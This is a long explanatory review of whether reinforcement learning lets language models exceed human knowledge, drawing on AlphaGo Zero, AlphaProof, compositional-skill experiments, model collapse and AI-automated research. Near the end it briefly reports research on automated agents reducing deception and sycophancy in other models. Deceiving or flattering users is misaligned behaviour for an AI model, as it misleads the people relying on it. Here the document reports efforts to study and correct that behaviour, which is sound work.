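1. Imitating people can make a system competent across many subjects, but probably not superhuman in most of them. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, and undiscovered theorems and technologies aren't in it.
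2. Further progress needs data that improve along with the system. Any fixed method of generating data will fall behind, but a system's own experience gets richer as its abilities grow.
3. Rewards have to come from the consequences of actions. If an expert scores an idea before anyone has tried it, the system can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues.
4. Reinforcement learning has matched or passed people where it had such experience and rewards, including in backgammon, Go, chess, poker and the video game StarCraft II.
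5. AI agents can now get the same kind of experience outside games, because they can run code, operate computers and observe measurable results.

The evidence for the fourth step is very good. The fifth step is the weak one, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge the difficulty. They write that the game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems. Training on human text then gave AI its breadth, but in their view the field gave up systems' ability to discover things for themselves. They cite DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, as early signs that a system can have both.

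Silver and Sutton also imagine an AI trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago, which would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that an AI cut off from such tests would only echo what people already believe. The example also counts against the idea that a system that starts from human text can't get beyond it, because the people who overturned Newton's mechanics had learned it first.

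Silver no longer expects language models to lead to superintelligence. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he predicts that trying to reach it through their coding and research abilities will fail. He left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Huang and Lin, who work for Sequoia, one of its investors, describe the company in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as building a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, with no pretraining. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and that by September it had hired three people who had worked with Silver on DeepMind's StarCraft program. The Decoder reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, disagree with Silver and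 think language models can still make a lot of progress.

The claim that a language model can do what AlphaZero did is therefore narrower than Silver's current position, and he is now one of its critics. Whether the claim is true depends on how much of what made Go so suitable for self-play also applies to language models.

### What Go supplied

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but it was given the exact rules of Go, so it could work out the position that any sequence of moves would lead to. A language model writing an argument can also work out its next state exactly, since that state is the old text plus one token. But it lacks a reliable way to judge a half-finished argument. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to judge positions from millions of completed games that all started from the same empty board, whereas arguments start from countless different questions, and a promising one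 can fail at the last step.

Looking ahead gets harder when an action has effects outside the text. A model can run a program and see the result within seconds, but testing a new drug takes far longer. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such delays limit how fast a system can learn from physical experience.

Go also has an exact winner. Human scoring rules aren't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled who owns which territory, so Silver and colleagues trained the program with scoring rules that a computer can always apply. The closest equivalents are the automatic checks that RLVR uses in mathematics and programming, and most other work has no check as good. Even these checks are less complete than the result of a Go game. Winning is the whole aim in Go, whereas a correct final number can follow from a bad argument, and a program can pass its tests and still contain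 faults.

A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so each side wins about half the time, the rate at which results are most informative. A fixed set of problems doesn't get harder as a language model improves, so the model needs a steady supply of new problems of the right difficulty. Systems such as Absolute Zero have the model write its own problems, but nothing guarantees that these will be worth learning from, whereas any opponent that beats a Go program has exposed a weakness in its play.

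The last advantage is that a Go player has at most 362 options per turn, one for each point on the board plus a pass. AlphaGo Zero's games also ended after at most 722 moves. Even two players moving at random will therefore finish a game with a winner, so the program had wins and losses to learn from on its first day.

A language model can't start from random output in this way. It needs pretraining on human text to get its first successes, and Yue and colleagues argue that this pretraining also limits which answers it tries. If the best method would look like nonsense to a person, the model may never try it.

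Go programs face a milder version of this risk, which AlphaGo Zero addresses by adding random noise during self-play. At the start of each search, it mixes the noise into the move probabilities with a weight of one quarter, so the search may try any move and can then reject the bad ones. Adding the same noise to a language model's token probabilities would soon turn an argument into gibberish, and plain RLVR has no search to reject bad tokens before they spoil the answer.

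AlphaGo Master provides the best evidence on whether starting from human data limits how far a program can improve. It is a closer parallel to a language model than AlphaGo Zero is, because it first learned from human games and then improved with the same reinforcement learning and search methods as AlphaGo Zero. It beat top professionals 60–0, so self-play can evidently take a program well past the people it first copied, at least when search corrects what it copied. Master lost to AlphaGo Zero by 11 games to 89, so starting from human games may have weakened it. But it also used features of the game that people had designed by hand, and the match result can't separate the effects of the two.

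### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is the closest anyone has come to applying the whole AlphaZero method to a language model. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean keeps track of what a proof has established and what it still has to show. At each step, AlphaProof picks a tactic, a short command that might simplify an expression or split a claim into parts, and Lean either rejects it or returns the new state of the proof. Proving a theorem in Lean therefore has exact rules and an exact result, as a board game does.

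AlphaProof's network is a language model with 3 billion parameters. It first learned to predict the next token on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, it has two outputs. One suggests tactics to try, and the other estimates how many steps remain. Since a tactic can be almost any piece of text, the search tries only a sample of the network's suggestions. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, and the search rates the position by its hardest part.

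Mathematics has no opponent to play against, and no single starting position that leads to all of it. Hubert and colleagues used a huge collection of problems instead. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, many of them different translations of the same problem. A bad translation still works as practice, because Lean can check a proof of whatever the statement means. AlphaProof chooses at random whether to try to prove or disprove a statement, so it can succeed even when the statement is false.

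For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the test. When it can't solve a problem, it generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and runs reinforcement learning on them before returning to the original. The variants partly serve as a well-matched opponent, since a few of them are likely to be hard but solvable.

Hubert and colleagues tested it on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving out geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. They measured computing time in hours or days on one TPU, Google's AI chip:

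| Method and average computing time per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best of the earlier systems listed had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each solution. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

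Training on variants helped, but the table overstates its advantage over search because it used far more computing power. Increasing search 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam. If search kept improving at that rate for each tenfold increase, another thousandfold increase, to 500 days, would add about 12 and 13 points. Training on variants for 500 days added 14.6 and 16.7. It may be much better than search at that scale, since the gains from search may well shrink, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

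The results from the main training run are more relevant to whether there is a ceiling. By the end of that run, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of the Olympiad problems with just 300 search simulations, and Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. Yue and colleagues found the reverse with RLVR, where the base model caught up when it had enough attempts. Search simulations aren't the same as separate attempts, and an early version might still catch up with more search than anyone has tried. But the result is consistent with training having extended what the model could do, in a system that had both search and an exact check.

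AlphaProof also shows that the method still depends on people, who supplied the original problems, the library of formal proofs and the pretraining text. By the end of the run, AlphaProof had proved or disproved nearly all of its 80 million statements, so it would soon have needed new ones. This fits Silver and Sutton's warning about fixed methods of generating data. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

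In these tests AlphaProof worked on problems that people had already solved, unlike the AI systems that settled open problems in 2026. Hubert and colleagues write that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematicians also invent new ones. AlphaGo Zero never needed to add to the rules of Go. A system would probably have to develop its own concepts to go far beyond human mathematics. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a new definition is worth having.

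### Sutton's objection

Sutton agrees that learning from experience can take AI past human knowledge, but he thinks today's language models are the wrong way to do it. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (July 2026) reported that Sutton plans to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power. Sutton and his cofounder, Khurram Javed, explain their reasons in Sequoia's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

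In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that methods that improve with more computing power eventually beat those that build in human knowledge. He thinks language models illustrate both halves of the lesson, because they can use enormous amounts of computing power but depend on the internet's finite stock of human knowledge, which will eventually hold them back.

He considers synthetic data, meaning training material that developers generate by computer, "a big mistake" as a way round this. He argues that any program that generates such data describes a tiny, partly wrong world, while the real one is too complex for any mind or simulator to capture. Javed adds that people still decide which synthetic data are good, and asks who would generate the data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. AlphaProof is a partial answer, because it can produce its own variants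 of problems and Lean can check whether it has solved them, but it relied on people for nearly everything before that stage.

Sutton also complains that a language model stops learning once it goes into use, because its parameters stay fixed. Reinforcement learning changes them, but only during a training phase that people set up and end. Javed says that simply updating a model on each new experience damages what it has already learned. He and Sutton think better algorithms can prevent this, but Javed expects developers would have to use them to train a new model from scratch.

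Neither Sutton nor Javed objects to human knowledge itself. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed is content for developers to do as much pretraining as they like, provided the system keeps learning afterwards. This is a milder position than Silver's plan to do without pretraining. Their objections are that the model doesn't keep learning and that people have to choose what it learns from, not that human text limits what it could ever learn.

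Sutton himself explains why this matters less in mathematics. AlphaGo could plan because people knew how the moves work, he says, and Lean likewise determines what follows from each step of a proof. He says no system has learned for itself how the world responds to its actions and then planned with what it learned. That is too strong, because his own essay with Silver cites a program that did this for Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Javed makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that no system has yet done this with abstractions it discovered for itself, like the private vocabulary an elite athlete develops for particular movements.

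If they are right, self-play could take a language model a long way in mathematics and in programming tasks whose results a computer can check, but much less far in a laboratory or a business, where nobody can write down the rules in advance.

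## The view that the ceiling moves one step at a time

The middle view accepts most of the evidence for sharpening but concludes that, although there is always a ceiling, each round of reinforcement learning can raise it. On this view, a round mainly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. But hard problems take many steps, and a model that has become reliable at each step can complete chains of steps that its base model would in practice never complete. The next round can then reward those longer solutions.

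### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single mistake spoils the answer, the model solves the problem with probability p^n:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 10^150 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1 in 140 billion |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
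| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves a 10-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts and a 50-step problem practically never. If training raises the per-step rate to 95%, the model solves the 10-step problem 60% of the time and the 50-step problem about once in 13 attempts. Training has only sharpened the individual steps, yet it has brought the 50-step problem within practical support, though not a 500-step problem.

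Training has to start with short problems and move to longer ones as the model improves. If the model gets each step right 50% of the time, 50-step problems are useless for training because every rollout fails. It solves a three-step problem 12.5% of the time, so 88% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success. Once practice on short problems has raised the rate per step to 95%, about 72% of groups on 50-step problems contain a success, so the model can train on those. Problems with 500 steps become useful only when the rate reaches about 99%, at which point one group in ten would contain a success.

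This doesn't contradict the formula behind the sharpening view, in which an answer's new probability is its old probability times some factor. The formula treats each question separately, so it leaves out how practice on one question affects others. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, practice on one can improve or damage its answers to others.

The argument holds only if practice on short problems improves the same steps when they occur inside long ones, and a model that can do each step can also do them in sequence.

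### Practising steps and practising chains

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tested the arithmetic directly, using four invented systems of symbols with rules for combining two elements. These systems were unlikely to have appeared in the models' pretraining data. In one system, each element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding them letter by letter, with A as 0 and Z as 25, wrapping around after Z. The paper trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on problems with one operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

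Before training, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Multiplying a trained model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

However, a model that fails a problem 128 times may still solve it with more attempts. The paper's example is a model with a 30% success rate per step, which solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time. Such a model would fail all 128 attempts with probability 73%, but would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability 92%. Some of the newly solved problems may therefore have already been within the starting models' practical support at the sample sizes that Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used. Training also made the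 Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that practice on single steps was not enough to teach a model to combine them. They wrote 25 functions with meaningless names that transform strings of characters. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts quotation marks around each character, turning "ab" into "«a»«b»". An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned what each function does by imitating worked examples. During reinforcement learning, it could not see the definitions and got a reward only when its final string was correct. The test used combinations of functions that the reinforcement learning had left out.

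One version of the model, trained only on single functions, learned to apply them with about 90% accuracy but not to combine them. If success at each step were independent, it would have scored about 81% on pairs and 73% on triples. Instead, it scored below 25% on pairs and close to zero on triples, where it usually ignored or misread the nesting.

When the reinforcement learning included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on triples and from 1% to about 15% on chains of four, although the model had never trained on anything longer than a pair. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs never got it above 2.6% on triples.

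On chains of five functions, the comparison over many attempts also gave the opposite result from the one by Yue and colleagues. The trained model led its starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, the gap shrank as attempts increased, as the sharpening view predicts. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the case for a ceiling rests partly on tests that base models could already do well given enough attempts, so there was little reason for training to produce anything new. Their own model also reached a limit, solving less than 4% of problems on chains of seven functions even with hundreds of attempts.

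The skill of combining steps carried over to another task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on the string functions, including pairs of them, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training that hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

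*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the earlier finding that models need to practise chains. Its problems use operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. In a chained problem, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Models that practised chains improved on both kinds of problem, while models that practised single-step problems for the same number of training steps improved little on chains.

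The gap was widest on tasks where the results of several branches of work have to be combined at the end. The models did almost perfectly on the single steps of these tasks, but practice on single steps left their scores on larger complete problems close to zero. He and colleagues give two reasons. Errors accumulate along a chain, as in the simple arithmetic, and the situations that arise in the middle of a chain differ from the ones a model sees when it practises a step in isolation. Because of the second reason, a model's success rate per step can differ between short and long problems.

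*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. Models that had learned two skills separately, often with accuracy above 69%, almost always failed on problems that required both.

A likely reason that practice on single steps worked in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* is that its longer problems repeat one kind of operation from left to right, like adding up a column of numbers, and language models can already do that. The string functions and data structures, by contrast, required the model to keep track of different operations and pass results between them.

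Reinforcement learning on multi-step problems can also fail. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model arithmetic with disguised numbers, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. The model improved substantially if the worked examples it saw before reinforcement learning had included two-part problems, but otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though it could do each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends the ability to combine steps but doesn't create it, and they acknowledge that this conflicts with the string-function results.

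The results may conflict because the two models began training on problems of different difficulty. The string-function model started with pairs, which it already solved some of the time, so it had successes to learn from. The arithmetic model started with problems of three parts or more. If it almost never solved one, it would have had little to reinforce, and starting with easier problems might have worked, though neither experiment tested this.

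Two further results favour the middle view. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a model pretrained on known chains of symbol-rewriting rules. Reinforcement learning then taught it to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. *Composition-RL* (2026) links existing problems so that the answer to one is needed to solve the next. Models that practised chains of two problems did better on chains of three than models that practised the original problems separately. The score rose from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one, so the effect isn't confined to very small models.

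### The edge of competence

If the ceiling moves in steps, training should work best on problems just beyond what the model can do reliably. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with models whose entire training they controlled. They generated word problems that each took a known number of arithmetic operations, such as problems about animals in a zoo. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems at one of four levels of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was right, which made lucky guesses much less of a concern.

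On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the score for one attempt but not for 128, whatever the difficulty of the training problems. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern. With 128 attempts, the base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations. But training on these problems raised its 128-attempt score, both on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues report that such gains vanish when the training problems are too easy or too hard.

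They argue that this reconciles the two sides of the debate. Studies that find only sharpening tend to use mathematics and programming tests that pretraining already covers well, while studies that find new abilities tend to use unfamiliar tasks that the base model can barely do. They recommend training on problems that a model fails on its first attempt but solves within many, then checking again which problems qualify as the model improves, because problems that were out of reach will have become solvable within many attempts. They didn't run these repeated rounds, so their experiment shows the ceiling moving only once.

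Difficulty also mattered in the experiments with disguised numbers. One model had learned, from examples with two to five steps, to find an unknown number by working backwards from the result. It succeeded 39% of the time on problems with six to nine steps. Reinforcement learning on these longer problems raised its success rate on them to 96%, while reinforcement learning on the shorter problems lowered that rate to 26%.

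The same model made no such progress on longer problems that are easier to solve by working forwards. It had been trained only on examples of working backwards, and it scored 12% on these problems both before and after reinforcement learning. A model trained on examples of both methods improved from 47% to 96% across both types of problem after reinforcement learning, mostly by learning which method suited which problem. Reinforcement learning made the models better at using and choosing between methods from their training examples, but it didn't teach the first model to work forwards.

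Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence on pretraining. They tested whether models could transfer their reasoning to problems with a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning did not produce this transfer when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but it did when simple examples of the setting made up 1%, even on the hardest problems.

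They also compared reinforcement learning with mid-training, a stage of further next-token prediction on a narrower set of worked solutions. With the same computing power, combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Mid-training is therefore another way to move the ceiling, and apparently an efficient one, but it requires worked solutions, which a program could generate in this experiment.

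Supporters of the middle view often cite ProRL, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that Wu and colleagues re-examined. Its developers reported large gains on reasoning puzzles that the starting model did badly on, which fits the idea of an edge of competence. But ProRL didn't start from a base model, so the comparison can't show whether training took it beyond what a base model can do. Critics also point out that its main chart allows each model only 16 attempts, which may be too few for the starting model to catch up, and that on some tests the final version did worse over many attempts than a version from the middle of training. Because of these problems, and because Wu and colleagues found that the model lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained, ProRL is weaker evidence for a moving ceiling than the controlled experiments are.

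### Three rounds with a teacher

The experiment in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* comes closest to the repeated process that the middle view describes. The researchers ran three rounds of training on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the start of each round, the model made 256 attempts at each training problem, which showed its current limit. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems on either side of that limit. The model learned to imitate these solutions, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning on a suitable range of problems.

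Across two years of AIME and a broader set of competition problems, this raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Before training, the five models had left 538 test problems unsolved between them. After three rounds, they solved 226 of these and failed 38 that they had previously solved. This is a much better ratio of gains to losses than Wu and colleagues found for ProRL.

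Ordinary RLVR still did better for one of the five models, Qwen3-8B, over 256 attempts on two of the three tests. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model that DeepSeek-AI had trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. Something in the test conditions, such as a limit on answer length, may have lowered the scores. If so, part of the gain could come from the models learning to work within those conditions.

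The results after each round are the most relevant to a ceiling that keeps moving. The researchers recorded them for three models, as the number of training problems, out of 1,948, that the model couldn't solve within 256 attempts:

| Model | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
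| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 71 | 58 | 48 |

Only Qwen3-8B kept improving. The other two models made nearly all their progress in the first round and had slipped back slightly by the third. The problems still unsolved may have been much harder than the rest, and a larger set of problems might have allowed further progress. Still, the table gives little support to the idea that each round reliably prepares the model for the next.

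It is also hard to count this as self-improvement, because the teacher supplied solutions to problems that the model couldn't solve. Each model saw between 60 and 103 such solutions over the three rounds, far fewer than distillation usually involves. But a few examples can have a large effect when they show a method the model lacks. The teacher was told to include a check halfway through, a look at an alternative approach and a final review, so the examples may have taught general habits as well as how to solve particular problems.

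The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the teacher. The models trained with ordinary RLVR had no teacher, and no group learned from the teacher without reinforcement learning afterwards. A comparison with only one of these groups could be misleading, but an experiment that included both would show whether reinforcement learning added anything to what the models had learned from the examples.

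A stronger model can help a weaker one catch up, but the best model has no such teacher and would have to get its bridging examples elsewhere. People could write them, which would keep the process dependent on human knowledge. The model could also find solutions itself by searching for much longer than usual, or practise on easier versions of a problem, as AlphaProof does. The middle view depends heavily on whether models can write useful practice problems for themselves.

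### A higher ceiling is still a ceiling

When readers of Yue and colleagues' study raised the argument about many steps in online discussions, others replied that the limit would still come, only later. If reinforcement learning only turns occasional success at a step into reliable success, the gains must end once the steps are reliable. By then, performance on long tasks might be exponentially better than the base model's, but the base model did so poorly on them that this needn't be impressive.

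The arithmetic only partly supports this objection. A success rate can't go above 100%, but the length of problem that a model can handle has no such limit. When errors are rare, a model solves about half of the problems whose number of steps is 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. That is about 14 steps at an error rate of 5%, 140 at 0.5%, and 1,400 at 0.05%. This length keeps growing for as long as training can keep cutting the error rate.

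Training need not run out of useful problems either. Whatever the error rate, there is some problem length at which the model succeeds half the time, and a pass or fail is most informative there. Longer problems can therefore partly fill the role of an equally strong opponent in Go. But a problem with ten times as many steps takes roughly ten times as much text to attempt, and the verifier still returns only a pass or a fail.

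A model that corrects its own mistakes can solve longer problems than the table suggests. If it makes an error on 5% of steps but corrects four out of five errors, its effective error rate is 1%, which raises its success rate on a 50-step problem from 8% to 61%. The simple model behind the table assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong, which is often untrue in mathematics and programming.

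The objection is much stronger when a problem contains a step that the model can hardly ever do. If the model gets each of 49 steps right 99.9% of the time but the remaining step right only once in a billion attempts, it will solve the whole problem less than once in a billion attempts, and perfecting the other steps would barely help. The model trained without any examples of working forwards was in roughly this position, as were the models for which a new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data.

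A step that looks impossible may break down into smaller ones. Any formal proof, however original, consists of elementary steps that a good language model can write correctly. The hard part is choosing them, because many steps are valid at every point and a poor choice may look fine until much later. Most of the experiments on combining skills don't require the model to make these choices. The string-function problems specify which functions to apply and in what order, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

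Countdown is an exception, because the player has to find the plan. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked which forms of expression a model learned to use in this game during reinforcement learning. The model solved problems with more numbers than it had trained on, using forms it hadn't met in training, so it had learned something general about choosing steps. But it mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before more deeply nested ones, and it continued to struggle more with expressions whose complicated part comes on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), than with others of the same depth. Both examples contain three operations, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine how far a model can get.

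## The view that AI-run research gets round the limits of any one model

On this view, it hardly matters whether reinforcement learning can take a model past its elicitation ceiling, because the ceiling applies only to one base model and developers keep making new ones. A trained model that can do useful AI research helps developers build a better base model. Reinforcement learning then draws out the new model's abilities, including greater research skill, and the cycle repeats.

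The argument can hold even if reinforcement learning creates no abilities that pretraining left out. Training only has to make a model reliable at research skills it learned from people's papers and code, and those skills have to be good enough to improve the next model.

### Ways to raise the next ceiling

The most direct way for AI-run research to get round a model's limits is to find better training methods. A base model's quality depends on how much computing power goes into pretraining and how efficiently the training method uses it. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computing power, developers can use the other half for a larger model or longer training, which raises the limit on what the model can do even without new human-written text.

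AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, did this on a small scale. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs and scores the results automatically, and builds on the best ones. It found a new way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one component of Gemini's training code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A hundred savings of that size would make training about 2.7 times as fast, provided that many exist and they don't overlap.

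AI can also prepare training material for the next model. A Gemini model translated the training problems for AlphaProof. Coding models can write practice tasks and the tests that score solutions, and look for faults in developers' existing tasks.

Developers can also train a model on problems that the previous model solved. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made an early version of this argument in a January 2025 comment on the forum LessWrong. He suggested that much of the point of a model like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was to produce training data for its successor. Once o1 reaches a right answer, developers can remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on the rest. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the program's own searches in a similar way.

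Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. Finding one solution takes about 100 million tokens, which is expensive, but a company pays for it once. The edited solution may be only 2,000 tokens long, and every later model can read it.

Solved problems alone wouldn't get a series of models very far past the ceiling, though. The first model can contribute only solutions it finds within the sampling budget, so progress still depends on whether learning from them makes harder problems reachable, as the middle view claims. Better training methods don't have this restriction. A model could help find a more efficient pretraining algorithm, and the resulting base model might solve mathematics problems that the first model would never have solved in any practical number of attempts.

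### Training on model-written text

One objection is that models get worse when trained on other models' text, an effect Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, a second copy on the first one's output, a third on the second one's, and so on. Given a prompt about medieval church building, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

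Rare material disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 uses an unusual but correct method, and each generation of models learns from 1,000 texts written by the last. The chance that none of those texts uses the method is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model that copied its training data exactly would then never use the method, and neither would any of its successors. Common material survives, so each generation is narrower than the one before.

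The experiment's main condition was harsh, because each generation's output completely replaced the original articles. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when developers keep all the old data and add the new. In their simplest case, a linear regression, replacing the data makes the error after n generations n times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, the error is instead

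1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times as large, which never exceeds 1.65 however many generations there are. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its errors do less damage.

Keeping the old data stops models from collapsing, but improving them requires a way to separate good output from bad. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained models on generated data for a matrix calculation and for summarising news. They found that even an imperfect verifier, which adds information the model lacked, could prevent collapse by selecting which examples to keep.

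Harder problems need a more accurate verifier. A verifier might accept every correct solution and 1% of incorrect ones. If a model is right 20% of the time, about 96% of the accepted solutions are correct. If it is right once in 1,000 attempts, only 9% of them are, and the next model would be trained mostly on mistakes. A proof checker such as Lean almost never accepts an incorrect proof. So model collapse is a serious problem for unfiltered text, and possibly for hard problems with unreliable checks, but it isn't a general reason why a model can't learn from an earlier model's output.

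### Research skill without new ideas

Ordinary research skill might be enough, because much AI research consists of choosing among known techniques, combining them and testing the results. A model that could do this as well as a good human researcher would be useful even if it never thought of anything a person couldn't, since a company can run many copies of it at once, day and night.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this skill, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Their eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, pretraining language models and fine-tuning existing ones. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each run can last up to 120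 hours and use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 of them.

For comparison, 24 people with relevant research experience worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task as the standard and asked how much computing a model needed to match it. If the best human attempt reached a score after 20 hours of computing and a model reached it after 10, the model counts as twice as efficient.

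The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard (95% confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, while a human attempt cost $9,123, or about 32 times as much. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores kept doubling at the same rate throughout, about every 14.6 months.

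An AI labeller also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by how far they departed from published methods, and none contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature. The same was true of the human submissions, 72% of which combined published components and 20% of which followed existing recipes. On these tasks, a model could outdo the experts by recombining known ideas, an ability that reinforcement learning could draw out of a base model. It is less clear whether larger advances in AI can come about this way, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if it comes to require new ideas.

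Unlike most research, each task also came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The models were also worse than the best-performing people at telling a real improvement from chance. Those people measured how much results varied between identical runs, while one of the best models rarely repeated an experiment.

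In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the whole research job, including the code, to agents built from Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and sycophancy. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and some data, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked its scores on safety tests, and tried again. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists, for example, three public tests that the agents worked on to reduce leaks of private information.

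The best methods greatly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on a test that the agents hadn't trained for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had to propose a method in one go, while the agents could improve theirs after seeing the scores. A more informative result is that starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help them.

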